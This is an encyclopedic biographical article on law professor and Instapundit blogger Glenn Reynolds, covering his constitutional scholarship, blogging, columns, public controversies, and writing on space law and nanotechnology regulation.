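# Glenn Harlan Reynolds: law professor, Instapundit blogger and writer on technology

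## Who is Glenn Reynolds, and what is his work as a law professor?

Glenn Harlan Reynolds (born 1960) is an American law professor at the University of Tennessee and the founder of Instapundit, a political blog he started in August 2001. He has also written about new technologies since the 1980s, beginning with the law of outer space. In the 1990s he turned to molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with molecular machines. In *An Army of Davids* (2006), he wrote about the singularity, a predicted point at which technology, especially machine intelligence, advances too fast for people to foresee what follows. He published *Seductive AI*, a book on artificial intelligence, in May 2026. The blog brought him most of his readers, but he came to these subjects as a lawyer.

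### Education and posts

Reynolds took his B.A. at the University of Tennessee in 1982 and his law degree at Yale in 1985. He joined the Tennessee law faculty in 1989, according to *Glenn Reynolds*, a biography on the website of the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. He was the Beauchamp Brogan Distinguished Professor of Law by about 2006, when Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, introduced him to its readers. He still has that title.

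His main academic fields are constitutional law and the law of technology. In *Veteran professor-journalist sees signs of hope for higher ed*, an interviewer for the campus news site The College Fix also listed administrative law, space law and, as a niche, the law of distilled spirits. He has won several awards for his scholarship and has testified before congressional committees on space law, international trade and domestic terrorism. *National Jurist* once named him one of 23 law professors to take before you die, which Reynolds mentions on the About page of his blog. In August 2026, *Happy 25th Anniversary to Professor Glenn Reynolds and the Instapundit Blog!* (LaChance, 2026) still described him as a professor at the Tennessee law school.

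### Penumbras and the right to bear arms

Much of his constitutional writing concerns the term *penumbra*, literally the half-shadow around the edge of a full shadow. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on contraceptives. No clause of the Constitution mentions a right to privacy, so Justice William O. Douglas inferred one from six provisions taken together, reasoning that specific guarantees in the Bill of Rights have penumbras that give them "life and substance". Conservative judges, professors and pundits ridiculed that passage for decades, according to *Penumbras, Presidential Immunity, and Pure Politics at the Supreme Court* (2024), on the legal blog Dorf on Law.

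Reynolds took penumbral reasoning seriously and looked for it among the people who mocked it, in an early article titled *Penumbral Reasoning on the Right* (1992). He and Brannon Denning, a frequent co-author, published a sequel, *Comfortably Penumbral* (1997). They found that federal courts were using penumbral reasoning more often and accepting it more readily. They welcomed the change because they expected it to bring judges closer to the text and structure of the Constitution, whereas critics usually complained that penumbras gave judges a license to invent rights.

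In the same years he was working on the Second Amendment, which concerns the right to keep and bear arms. Scholars disagreed over whether it protects individuals or only a collective interest, such as that of the states in their militias. In *A Critical Guide to the Second Amendment* (1995), Reynolds surveyed the cases, the history and the scholarship on both sides and put together what he called the "Standard Model", the view that every responsible, law-abiding adult has a right to possess ordinary civilian arms. The label was itself persuasive, since it made one side of a dispute sound like settled science. Opponents kept writing, and when the law professor David Yassky offered a rival theory, Denning and Reynolds (2002) replied in *Telling Miller's Tale* that those who rejected the individual right had only recently begun to square their view with text, history and structure. Reynolds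 also thought the amendment useful for teaching, and he wrote the part on the worldview of the Constitution's framers in a joint article by Volokh, Cottrol and colleagues (1998), *The Second Amendment as Teaching Tool in Constitutional Law Classes*.

The Supreme Court adopted the individual-right reading in 2008 and applied it to the states in 2010. Reynolds then combined his two subjects in *Second Amendment Penumbras* (2012). He treated the core right as part of "normal constitutional law" and asked what it might imply beyond that core, and whether its new status could strengthen other rights that courts rarely enforce.

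He took the same approach to the Third Amendment, which forbids the government to quarter soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent. Almost nobody litigates it. In *Third Amendment Penumbras* (2015), Reynolds read it as a general protection of domestic life that might limit state rules on childrearing, "affirmative consent" laws on sexual conduct, and invasions of electronic privacy. His keywords for the article include malware and spyware. Extending the amendment from soldiers in a house to government software on a home computer is ingenious, but courts have given the idea little support so far. Reynolds holds the conclusions of both essays tentatively, and subtitled each "Some Preliminary Observations".

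### The vice president's powers

*Is Dick Cheney Unconstitutional?* examines an argument that Vice President Cheney's office made briefly and soon replaced with a less controversial one. The office had argued that the vice president is really a legislative official, so certain obligations of the executive branch did not bind him. Reynolds (2008) thought this argument had considerable merit, but that its implications were bad for Cheney. The *Northwestern University Law Review* published the article online in November 2007 and in print the next year.

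Article I of the Constitution, which covers Congress, makes the vice president the presiding officer of the Senate, with a vote only to break ties. The Constitution spells out no other duties for the office except replacing a president who dies or cannot serve. The Supreme Court has held more than once that legislative officials may not exercise executive power. Reynolds reasoned that if the vice president is a legislative official, a president may not give the vice president large parts of the executive's work, as George W. Bush had done with Cheney. He concluded that such delegation was "probably unconstitutional and certainly unwise".

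He made the case again in *The New York Times* in October 2008, shortly before the presidential election. He conceded that the courts would likely treat the matter as a political question and decline to rule on it, so he asked Congress to pass a law barring vice presidents from exercising executive power. He also argued that a vice president who wasn't involved in the administration's work would be untainted by its scandals and could take over if one forced the president out.

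Althouse (2008), a law professor who also blogs, quoted the piece and was not inclined to accept its argument. She would instead say that one branch may not use another's power unless a specific clause allows it. The president has a legislative role in the veto, and the Senate has a judicial one in trying impeachments, yet nobody concludes that the president belongs to Congress. By the same logic, presiding over the Senate need not take the vice president out of the executive branch. Matthew Franck, in National Review, was ruder, calling the question fit for law students avoiding their exam reading. He also objected that Reynolds slid from saying that the practice "raises" constitutional questions to calling it unconstitutional. Franck admitted he was too tired to read the longer version, where Reynolds more carefully made his argument depend on how far the vice president is a legislative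 official. Althouse's objection addresses that condition and is harder to answer than Franck's.

### *Ham Sandwich Nation*

Reynolds reached a wider public with *Ham Sandwich Nation* (2013), a seven-page essay in the online supplement of the *Columbia Law Review*. The title comes from an old joke that a good prosecutor can persuade a grand jury, the panel of citizens that approves criminal charges, to indict a ham sandwich. The essay opens with two cases. The television host David Gregory held up a thirty-round ammunition magazine on air in Washington, where possessing one was a crime. The prosecutor agreed that the violation was clear but declined to charge him. The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz downloaded academic articles from a closed database. In Reynolds's telling, federal prosecutors pursued him so hard that he killed himself while facing a possible fifty years in prison.

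Reynolds attributed the contrast to the quantity of law. He cited a count of more than 4,000 federal crimes, spread over some 27,000 pages of the federal code, with related regulations filling many thousands more. He also retold a story from the legal scholar Tim Wu about young federal prosecutors in New York who used to name a famous person, such as Mother Teresa, and compete to find an obscure offense that could send that person to prison. If nearly everyone has broken some law, a prosecutor can choose a person first and then look for a crime.

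Reynolds argues that suspects have extensive constitutional rights against the police, and defendants have still more in court, but hardly anything restrains a prosecutor's decision to charge. That decision often determines the outcome, because prosecutors can pile up charges until even an innocent person prefers a plea bargain to the risk of a trial. A defendant who misjudges that risk goes to prison, while a prosecutor who charges someone wrongly loses the case but has absolute immunity from lawsuits over it.

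Most of his remedies would make the charging side bear some of the cost:

- Courts would replace absolute immunity with a qualified immunity that covers only good faith.
- The prosecution would pay a defendant's legal fees in proportion to the charges that fail. If it brings twenty and wins one, it pays nineteen twentieths, or 95 percent.
- After a conviction, the judge or jury would learn what plea deal the prosecution had offered before passing sentence, and might wonder why five years had become twenty.
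- The most drastic option is a ban on plea bargains, so that prosecutors would have to prove every charge in open court or drop it.

He also doubted that breaches of regulations should carry criminal penalties. He drew on a federal judge's 1965 opinion, which defended a prosecutor's refusal to sign an indictment partly on the ground that federal crimes had become too complex for grand jurors. Reynolds argued that if grand jurors cannot follow the law with a case in front of them, it is absurd to presume that ordinary citizens know it.

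The essay is stronger on the incentives than on the size of the problem. Reynolds granted that most people remain safe, since prosecutors have limited resources and usually act soundly, and he didn't estimate how often they fail to. The fee rule also has a gap because it counts charges without considering their seriousness. If a murder charge succeeded and a trivial one failed, the bill would be split evenly. But he offered the essay as the start of a discussion, and it did start one. A blogger at Outside the Beltway, in *Due Process When Everything Is A Crime*, called it "completely intelligible to a non-lawyer" and joked that this set a dangerous precedent. Two years later, a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Nation's zeal to prosecute* (2015), relayed the argument.

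### Books on ethics rules, education and judges

In his books on institutions, Reynolds also criticizes people who make decisions without bearing the consequences, though the earliest, *The Appearance of Impropriety* (1997), has a different target. In it, he and Peter W. Morgan argued that the ethics rules and investigations of the years after Watergate had harmed government, business and society. Such rules regulate how conduct looks, so an official can follow all of them and still behave badly, while an honest one can be brought down by the mere appearance of wrongdoing.

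Fifteen years later Reynolds turned to education. In *The Higher Education Bubble* (2012), part of Encounter Books' Broadside series of short polemical books, he compared college to the housing market before 2008. He argued that cheap credit lets students pay more, so colleges charge more, and students then borrow even more against salaries they may never earn in an uncertain job market. Colleges get their money whether or not students earn those salaries. He extended the attack to public schools in another Broadside, *The K-12 Implosion* (2013), arguing that Americans were spending ever more on them for worse results and that parents were starting to leave for new alternatives. *The New School: How the Information Age Will Save American Education from Itself* (2014) is more hopeful.

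The comparison with a bubble has a serious weakness, because house prices crash when owners rush to sell, and a graduate cannot sell a degree. Without a resale market, nothing can set off a panic, so one should expect at most a slow decline in which fewer students enroll and weaker colleges cut prices or close. Such a forecast is hard to date and almost as hard to refute. Reynolds's own later account fits a slow decline better than a crash. He told The College Fix that enrollment was declining, that Americans had begun to doubt the return on their money, and that lawmakers were watching universities more closely. "Higher ed has figured out that the gravy train is over," he said. He was judging his own prediction, however, and demographic change could also account for part of any fall in enrollment.

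In *The Judiciary's Class War* (2018), another Broadside, Reynolds divided Americans into "Front Row" and "Back Row" kids. The front row did well in school, attended selective universities and now runs most institutions, including the courts. Reynolds thinks this narrow background affects which cases judges hear and how they rule, and he wants more judges from outside the coastal elite, according to Weingarten's *My Interview with Instapundit on 'The Judiciary's Class War'*. Weingarten conducted the interview for the book's publisher and did not press him. Reynolds, a Yale graduate with a named chair, is a front-row kid himself, though that does not make his diagnosis wrong. He returned to the theme in a 2022 book review for the online magazine Law & Liberty, complaining that the Supreme Court had grown more standardized and less interesting.

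### His politics

In *Instajournalism* (2003), an interview for a Harvard-hosted blog, Reynolds preferred "techno-libertarian" to "conservative" as a description of himself. Townhall's profile *De Pasquale's Dozen with Instapundit's Glenn Reynolds* (2013) uses the label "libertarian transhumanist"; a transhumanist favors using technology to take human beings beyond their natural limits. The profile also quotes his best-known summary of his views, from 2004, in which he wished for a country where "happily married gay couples had closets full of assault weapons". He has also taken liberal positions on abortion and the war on drugs.

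Others have usually placed him on the right, with some reason. *Glenn Reynolds '85JD* (Yale Alumni Magazine, 2008) offered him as proof that not every Yale graduate is a liberal. Reynolds told The College Fix that hopeful signs for universities included state laws against critical race theory and the campaign by Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, against diversity programs at public colleges. A strict libertarian might hesitate to let politicians decide what professors teach, though one could answer that a state may set terms for the universities it funds.

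On his About page, Reynolds described his interests with little reference to party. He wrote that he was interested in everything, but chiefly in "the intersection between advanced technologies and individual liberty", and that the vast majority of his writing touched on it in some way. That claim is overstated for his legal work. His writing on spyware and the Swartz prosecution fits the description, but his work on the vice presidency and ethics rules fits only if any limit on official power counts as a gain for liberty, as Reynolds would probably say it does.

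## How did Instapundit begin, and where did it lead him as a columnist?

Reynolds started Instapundit in August 2001, while he was teaching a class on Internet law. He told the university's student newspaper, in a report that Soltan (2007) reposted on a blog, that he began it as a hands-on exercise for the class. He wasn't sure why it had become so popular, but guessed that more people than he had imagined shared his "odd collection of interests".

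### From class exercise to warblog

The first posts were short remarks on that summer's politics, including one from August 10 headed "So far so good for Bush". In *Blogging Gets Serious in 2001 With Warblogs and Movable Type*, MacManus mentions mild posts about Democrats who missed Bill Clinton. Most popular blogs of the time were part diary and part list of interesting links. After September 11 Reynolds posted repeatedly about war, and Instapundit became the typical warblog, a blog devoted to the attacks and the wars that followed. Some established bloggers disliked the newcomers. Rael Dornfest, who helped create a format for distributing blog posts, wrote years later that they "took something from the people who were blogging before".

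Instapundit, however, drew many readers. "People were looking for [other] news sources," Reynolds told Phillips (2002), in *Where Joe Bloggs can have his say*, and he thought they valued the personal connection with a blogger. By August 2002 Instapundit had roughly 50,000 visitors a day, about as many as the website of an average serious American magazine. A blog by Eugene Volokh, the law professor who had written with Reynolds on teaching the Second Amendment, averaged 2,000. In July 2003 *Instajournalism* reported that the argument over invading Iraq had raised Instapundit's traffic to 220,000 visits a day. Because the 50,000 figure is for visitors rather than visits, part of the rise may come from the same people checking the page more often during a war.

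Reynolds was not paid for any of this. He called it a hobby and threatened to quit as soon as it felt like work. He also thought it was part of a professor's job, which includes educating the public. He told Phillips that writing about the Constitution on a blog was like speaking to a community group but reached more people. Another reason he gave was "I like having my ideas noticed."

### How the blog works

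A typical Instapundit post links to something elsewhere on the web and adds a quoted passage or a comment, sometimes a single word such as "Heh" or "Indeed". The Village Voice observed that the blog often had dozens of posts a day, which gave readers a reason to keep coming back. It also cited a count by Technorati, a blog-tracking service, that ranked Instapundit second on the Internet by the number of sites linking to it.

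This form gave one person unusual power to direct readers. Reynolds could point to twenty subjects in a day, while a columnist might publish a thousand words a week on one, and every link could send part of his audience to another site. If one in fifty of his visitors in 2002 followed a given link, the linked site would gain 1,000 readers, half of what Volokh's blog drew on an average day. Bloggers called such a surge an "Instalanche". Anyone who hoped for one had good reason to link to Instapundit, and those links raised its standing further.

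He used this power to help beginners. In April 2002 he listed well over two hundred blogs whose writers said his had inspired them, and "-pundit" became a common ending for blog names. Lail (2013), a Knoxville journalist, wrote that many bloggers in and far beyond the city credited Reynolds with encouraging them. His ideas also reached the press. He once suggested that the Hashemites, the dynasty that rules Jordan, should replace the Saudi royal family, and he told Phillips that the proposal had appeared in newspaper columns and *The Economist*.

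The drawback of getting the news through one man's links is that he chooses which news you see. Critics were already complaining in 2002 that bloggers formed mutual appreciation societies. On Iraq, the host of *Instajournalism* thought Reynolds had aired the arguments for and against the war more thoroughly than any newspaper he read. Paul Campos, a law professor at the University of Colorado, later accused Reynolds of spending years repeating the Bush administration's propaganda about Iraqi weapons. Both accounts could be accurate, since a blogger can link to opposing views every day and still use his comments to push readers toward his own.

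Reynolds saw blogging as a defense of free speech. In a *Wall Street Journal* piece of June 2005, which the profile *InstaPundit.com* quotes, he argued that scandals in the established media would put press freedom at risk. The best protection, he wrote, would be "a public that sees free speech as something it participates in". He developed this view in *An Army of Davids*. Several other writers later joined Instapundit and now help choose its links.

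### The Carnegie Mellon study

In 2007 Jure Leskovec, Andreas Krause, Carlos Guestrin and three colleagues published *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks*, which produced the best-known ranking of Instapundit. They asked which blogs a person with limited time should read to catch big stories early. The problem resembles placing a few sensors in a city's water pipes to detect contamination quickly, and they solved both with the same algorithm.

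According to the university's press release, *Carnegie Mellon algorithm identifies top 100 blogs for news* (2007), the researchers analyzed 2006 posts from 45,000 blogs that actively linked to others. They used links and time stamps to trace how a story spread from one blog to the next, which they called a cascade. A blog's readers find the story when the blog joins the cascade, so a blog scores well if it joins while much of the cascade is still to come.

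Nobody can test every possible set of 100 blogs out of 45,000. The algorithm instead picks the blog with the highest score on its own, then the one that adds most to the first, and so on. This works because the returns diminish, a property mathematicians call submodularity. If *F* is the score of a set of blogs, *A* is a small set and *B* a larger set containing it, then for any further blog *s*:

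*F*(*A* + *s*) − *F*(*A*) ≥ *F*(*B* + *s*) − *F*(*B*)

A new blog helps someone who reads five blogs at least as much as someone who reads those five and fifty others. A standard theorem therefore guarantees that picking blogs one at a time falls at most 37 percent short of the best possible score. Leskovec (2009) reports in lecture slides that a bound calculated from the data reduced the possible shortfall to 13 percent.

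Instapundit came first. The algorithm starts with the best single blog, so by this measure, a person who could read only one of the 45,000 blogs in 2006 would have done best with Instapundit. The lower places are harder to interpret. Don Surber's blog came second because it added the most to Instapundit, and it may not have been second best by itself.

The result also depends on assuming that every blog takes the same effort to read. Leskovec notes in his slides that this rule favors large, popular blogs, and he gives Instapundit as an example. When the researchers instead limited a reader to 5,000 posts in total, the list was quite different and blogs that summarized the news dominated it. A blog with a dozen posts a day would use nearly 4,400 of those in a year.

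The ranking irritated some bloggers. Zivkovic (2007), in *This must be bad math*, questioned the use of a list that put his own abandoned blog third, and said Instapundit deserved the top spot only for people who wanted disinformation. His abandoned blog ranked so high because the data were old. His complaint about accuracy is a fair warning, because the study measured how early a blog joined a spreading story and ignored whether the story was true. One of his commenters added that the method favors people who filter the news over people who produce it.

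A story might also spread because Reynolds had linked to it, and his early link would then raise the score even though he had helped to make the story big. The study is therefore good evidence that Instapundit was near the center of the traffic in 2006, but weaker evidence that Reynolds was unusually good at spotting news.

### Hosts, broadcasts and columns

Instapundit began on Blogspot, a free hosting service, and had its own web address by August 2002. It later moved to Pajamas Media, since renamed PJ Media, a company built around mostly conservative bloggers. Reynolds also recorded a podcast, *The Glenn and Helen Show*, with the psychologist Helen Smith, and presented *InstaVision*, an interview program on the company's video service, PJTV. More recently he started a Substack newsletter, where he writes essays.

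The blog also brought him invitations from editors. One of his earliest regular outlets was TCS Daily, then called Tech Central Station, an online magazine of technology and public policy. He wrote a weekly column for it and regularly covered nanotechnology.

DCI Group, a Washington lobbying and public relations firm, published the magazine, and companies such as ExxonMobil, Microsoft and McDonald's sponsored it. In *Meet the Press*, a 2003 article in *The Washington Monthly*, Nicholas Confessore argued that the magazine amounted to lobbying in the form of journalism, because its articles so often supported the interests of its sponsors and DCI's clients. The magazine maintained that its sponsors shared its faith in technology and free markets, and that the opinions it printed belonged to the writers alone. Even if that was true, much of the criticism would still apply, since a publisher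 can get the opinions it wants by choosing writers who already hold them. Confessore was criticizing the magazine as a whole, and Reynolds was enthusiastic about new technology long before he wrote for it.

By August 2002 he was also writing for the Fox News website. According to Phillips, he used it to attack proposals that he said would criminalize electronic music. He then wrote about a wider range of topics for MSNBC's site. A June 2006 piece discussed "the mommy wars", the quarrel over whether mothers should work outside the home.

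A version of his About page from some time after *An Army of Davids* appeared in 2006 lists him as a contributing editor at *Popular Mechanics* and a columnist at *The Washington Examiner*. His *Examiner* column was mainly about politics and public policy, and in 2010 he used it to try out the argument about a higher education bubble that he later made into a book. He went on to *USA Today*, where by 2016 he was writing twice a week on politics and law, and then to the *New York Post*, where he writes mostly about national politics. Over two decades, his columns moved from a specialist technology site to general newspapers and dealt less with technology.

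### The 2007 post on Iran

In February 2007 the Bush administration said that Iran was supplying weapons to insurgents in Iraq. Reynolds replied on Instapundit that this had long been obvious and that neither high-profile diplomacy nor an invasion was the right response. He wrote that the United States should be "responding quietly, killing radical mullahs and iranian atomic scientists", while supporting insurgencies inside Iran and damaging the clerics' businesses abroad. Opinio Juris' *Would Assassinating Iranian Civilians Be Legal?* (2007) reproduces the post.

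Glenn Greenwald answered the same day in Salon's *Extremist Bush supporter calls for murder of scientists* (2007). He wrote that Congress had not authorized force against Iran and that every president since Gerald Ford had issued or kept an executive order against assassination. Campos then wrote a newspaper column calling Reynolds "The Right's Ward Churchill", a reference to the Colorado professor whose remarks about the victims of September 11 had led to demands for his dismissal. Campos said it was worth asking the University of Tennessee what limits it placed on Reynolds's behavior.

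Reynolds defended himself in two blog posts and a guest column. He argued that it was "perfectly fine to kill people who are working on atomic bombs" for a country that had said it wanted to use them against America and its allies. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sure It's Illegal Now, But…* quotes him as saying that only an executive order forbade assassination and that "nothing prevents the president from rescinding that order". The post replied that by this logic kidnapping is legal, since Congress could repeal the law against it. Campos (2007), in *Paul Campos' response to Glenn Reynolds*, added that Iran had never threatened to use nuclear weapons against the United States.

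Volokh partly defended Reynolds on his own blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. He thought Campos wanted to shut down a debate that serious people ought to have, and he cited a 1989 government memorandum that allowed many targeted killings. But he doubted the policy itself, arguing that free countries gain from a norm against assassination because their own scientists and politicians are easier targets, and that Iran could probably replace a dead scientist with one nearly as good.

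Kevin Heller, writing at Opinio Juris, found that the memorandum mostly hurt Reynolds's case. It describes assassination in peacetime as a breach of international law whether or not an executive order forbids it, so rescinding the order would not be enough. For wartime, it lists weapons scientists in key positions as a prime example of civilians who might be lawful targets, which is the best support Reynolds had. Heller thought that even in wartime this would not cover clerics who merely preached hostility.

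Much therefore depended on whether there was a war. Reynolds said that Iran had been at war with the United States since 1979. When critics pointed out that this would make traitors of the Reagan officials who secretly sold arms to Iran, he answered that Iran was at war with America but America was not at war with Iran. One side can start an armed conflict, so the distinction isn't absurd, but it doesn't establish that Iran's actions had started one in the legal sense. Without such a conflict, the wartime rules would not apply.

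Even some harsh critics wanted the university to stay out of the dispute. Leiter (2007), in *Paul Campos's Problem with the First Amendment and Academic Freedom*, called Reynolds's views "morally depraved" but said the university should answer "Absolutely nothing" if asked what it planned to do. Reynolds kept his post and his blog. The dispute came up again in January 2012, when a bomb destroyed a car in Tehran during a series of killings of Iranian nuclear scientists. Greenwald, in Salon (2012), recalled the intense reaction to Reynolds's suggestion, especially among progressive writers.

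### The 2016 tweet

On September 21, 2016, protesters blocked an interstate highway in Charlotte, North Carolina, during unrest after a police officer fatally shot Keith Lamont Scott, a Black man. Reynolds tweeted a news report about people stopping traffic and surrounding vehicles, and added, "Run them down." Twitter suspended his account for some hours and restored it on condition that he delete the tweet. He deleted it and posted a link to a copy, as Mediaite's *USA Today Suspends Columnist (Instapundit) for a Month* (2016) reported.

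His first response was defiant. He said on Hugh Hewitt's radio show the next morning that he would "probably not" write the same words again, but Talking Points Memo quotes him as adding, "I don't apologize for the sentiment." He argued that surrounding cars on a highway was itself violent.

Later that day *USA Today* suspended his column for a month. Its editorial page editor, Bill Sternberg, said the tweet "can be interpreted as an incitement to violence", according to iMediaEthics' *USA Today Suspends Glenn Reynolds for 'Run Them Down' Tweet*. Reynolds now apologized to the paper's readers and to his followers. Power Line's *Under investigation* (2016) reprints his account of the evening when "one of my 580,000 tweets blew up". He had been following the riots amid reports of violence, and a local reporter had interviewed a truck driver who feared for her life as a mob looted her cargo.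 He admitted that readers could easily take his words as advice to go out of their way to hit protesters. He said he had meant that drivers in danger from a violent mob should not stop. He recalled Reginald Denny, a truck driver whom a mob nearly beat to death in the 1992 Los Angeles riots. The tweet, he said, should have read "Keep driving" or "Don't stop".

Reynolds withdrew the wording in his apology but kept the opinion, so the apology contradicts the radio interview less than it may seem. His explanation is plausible, but "run them down" ordinarily means hitting people on purpose, and a law professor could be expected to notice that. His blogging habits probably contributed. For fifteen years he had written three-word comments on links, mostly for regular readers who knew his views, while a tweet can reach thousands of strangers without any context.

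His defenders mostly focused on the punishment. Gillespie (2016) warned in *In Defense of Instapundit Glenn Reynolds, Suspended from Twitter* that chilling speech drives people away. FIRE, a campus free-speech group, accepted that Twitter and *USA Today* could set their own rules, but it objected to the review that law school dean Melanie Wilson had opened, because a public university must respect the First Amendment. The group considered the tweet protected speech. American law lets the state punish incitement only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The tweet came closer to incitement than the Iran post had, since the cars and the protesters were on the road that night, but it addressed no particular driver.

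Inside Higher Ed reported that Wilson examined the facts, the faculty handbook and the law, and consulted Reynolds, university leaders and the university's lawyers. On September 27 she announced that the school would take no disciplinary action. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *UTK professor avoids disciplinary action from school for tweet* (2016), she wrote that the tweet "was an exercise" of his First Amendment rights, though it had offended many people at the school and beyond. Reynolds also emailed an apology to the law school, according to *2016*, a look back by the student newspaper, The Daily Beacon.

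## How did he come to write about space and nanotechnology?

Reynolds came to new technology through space law. In 1989 he and Robert P. Merges published the textbook *Outer Space: Problems of Law and Policy*, followed by a second edition in 1997. The National Space Society promotes the settlement of space, and its *Glenn H. Reynolds Biography* lists him as a former chairman of the society's executive committee and a former member of a White House advisory panel on space policy.

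### Property on the Moon

In early 2001, Reynolds wrote about the old question of whether anyone can own land on the Moon. His essay appeared in *Ad Astra*, the National Space Society's magazine, as part of a set called the *2001 NSS Roadmap*.

Reynolds began with a Roman doctrine under which a landowner's property extends upward without limit. Under that rule, each owner's property would sweep across the sky as the Earth turns, briefly taking in entire galaxies. The Moon would go to countries near the equator, which suited neither the United States nor the Soviet Union. Each also feared the other getting there first more than it wanted to get there itself. So they agreed to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose Article II bars "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies. He called this a hedge, since each side gave up the chance to claim the Moon and could stop worrying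 that the other would.

Reynolds claimed that American and Soviet space spending peaked in 1967 and dropped as soon as the Outer Space Treaty existed, because the winner of the race to the Moon could no longer claim it. But NASA's spending peaked in 1966, before anyone had signed the treaty. By then the United States had paid for much of the development of its Moon rocket, so its spending would probably have fallen anyway.

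He read the treaty as allowing people and companies to own things in space, because it mentions only national appropriation. But it does nothing to define or protect their rights, which puts off investors. He thought the Moon Treaty of 1979 would have been worse. It declares the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and calls for international rules to govern their use. The L5 Society, a space-settlement group that later merged into the National Space Society, opposed it in 1980, as did mining and aerospace companies, and no major space power ratified it.

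Reynolds argued that investors need legal protection as well as freedom from regulation, and pointed to the economic troubles of the former Soviet Union as a sign of this. He wanted a "claims" system that would reward whoever found and developed a resource, preferably under a treaty among the space powers. Separate national laws were his last resort, because other countries might see them as illegitimate or respond with hostility.

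Governments have since gone far with the last of these approaches. Reason's *Why You Can't Settle Mars or Colonize the Moon Without Real Property* (2026) recounts how a 2015 law gave Americans the right to own and sell resources they obtain in space. The United States then drew up the Artemis Accords, under which extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The accords have 67 signatories, but Russia and China reject them, and China worries that the United States may use them to assert sovereignty over lunar resources, which is close to the friction Reynolds predicted. The question of who can own land in space remains unresolved.

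Reason also attributes to the textbook an argument against private ownership: if states cannot own territory in space, they cannot grant their citizens exclusive rights to it. The quoted sentence uses the phrase "will be argued", so Reynolds and Merges may only have been presenting a position for discussion. The argument is better than Reynolds acknowledges in his 2001 essay, because a title is worth little unless a government enforces it. Alan Wasser and Douglas Jobes, two legal scholars, reply that a government can recognize a settler's claim without granting it. That would help settlers who already occupy the land, but not investors who want a secure title before anyone leaves Earth.

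Reynolds returned to the subject in his 54-page book *America's New Destiny in Space* (2020). He divided the history of spaceflight into a "visionary" phase, a "command-economy" phase directed by governments, and a "sustainable" phase, now beginning, in which spaceflight pays its own way. To speed up the change, he recommended light regulation, cash prizes, and a government that buys services as an ordinary customer would. A 2021 review of the book in The Space Review questioned his faith in prizes. The original X Prize dates from 1996, but the first commercial customer flew 25 years later, with a company that had never competed for the prize. SpaceX grew by winning government awards, many at fixed prices. The objection weakens his case for prizes but supports his case for the government as a customer.

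### From space to nanotechnology

The movements for space settlement and molecular nanotechnology shared some members. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularize molecular nanotechnology, was associate editor of the L5 Society's magazine in 1984 and later joined the National Space Society's Board of Governors, according to Foresight Institute's *"The Case Against Mars" by Drexler (1984)* (2001). Reynolds became a director of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded and that promotes the responsible development of the technology.

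His first article on nanotechnology, written with Frederick A. Fiedler, was *Legal Problems of Nanotechnology: An Overview* (1994). *Environmental Regulation of Nanotechnology* followed in the *Environmental Law Reporter* in 2001. In the author's note, he traced some of its ideas to the 1994 article and others to conversations, "too numerous to list or even recall", at Foresight conferences and on the websites Nanodot and Slashdot. He called the necessary legal thinking "a group project". Law professors don't usually credit strangers in online forums.

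### How molecular nanotechnology would work

Ordinary manufacturing cuts, casts or grinds a lump of material into shape, while living things build from the bottom up. The molecular machinery in a fertilized egg and its descendant cells builds a body of some 75 trillion cells. Reynolds took this as an "existence proof" that molecular machines can make large and complex objects. He also cited the physicist Richard Feynman, who had said decades earlier that the principles of physics did not seem to rule out maneuvering things atom by atom.

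Drexler's plan depended on *assemblers*, programmable machines about the size of bacteria. An assembler would work in a liquid containing the raw materials, mostly carbon. It would seize an atom with a selectively sticky arm, hold it against the workpiece until a chemical bond formed, and then fetch the next atom in its program. One assembler would take too long to make anything visible, so vast numbers would work in parallel. Drexler calculated that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm could move about fifty million times as fast, so a million movements a second would be like one a minute for a person.

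Reynolds compared biotechnology to making clothes by training silkworms to weave, because it can use only the substances and mechanisms that living cells can handle. An assembler would be more like an automatic loom. He expected assemblers to produce little waste and to make cars so light that electric and even solar-powered models would become practical. Tiny devices might clean poisoned groundwater, clear blocked arteries or kill cancer cells.

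The most notorious danger was "gray goo". Replicators, machines that copy themselves from materials found in nature, might turn the entire living world into more replicators. Reynolds relied on an analysis by the researcher Robert Freitas, who found that this could hardly happen by accident and would be quite difficult to do on purpose. Drexler, whose 1986 book had helped start the worry, later called such scenarios "popular fantasies".

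Reynolds worried more about weapons. An artificial "disease" agent might lie harmless in a victim's body until a signal activated it, and other devices might alter the brain chemistry of whole populations. But he thought germs would be the greater threat for decades, because nobody would soon design a device as deadly as smallpox.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, feared that nanotechnology would also help to create intelligent machines that outcompete humanity. Reynolds answered that anyone who glances at the headlines can see that the cleverest people don't rule the world. The joke is good, but it is a weak reply because Joy had in mind machines far more intelligent than any person. We can learn little about such machines from the small differences in intelligence among politicians.

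### The case against a ban

He published his fullest treatment of nanotechnology in November 2002 as a report for the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, and then in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* as *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003). He compared three policies: a ban, a military monopoly, and modest regulation of civilian research. He set aside the option of having no special rules because he thought it politically unlikely, whatever its merits.

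Joy had proposed relinquishment, which means giving up research on a technology because it is too dangerous. Reynolds thought a voluntary version would soon have to become a harsh ban, and that the ban would meet four obstacles:

- **Definition.** A ban on assemblers alone would leave researchers free to do almost everything that leads to one. A broader ban would take in chipmaking and much of biotechnology.
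- **Concealment.** Nuclear programs need conspicuous plants, but nanotechnologists use computers and microscopes, and laboratories often build the microscopes themselves.
- **Bureaucracy.** Officials would have to approve any research near the forbidden area in advance, which would slow down honest scientists and miss the secret ones.
- **Perfection.** If a ban stopped 99.999 percent of the research, a rogue state in the remainder would have a monopoly, and everyone else would lack the means to defend themselves.

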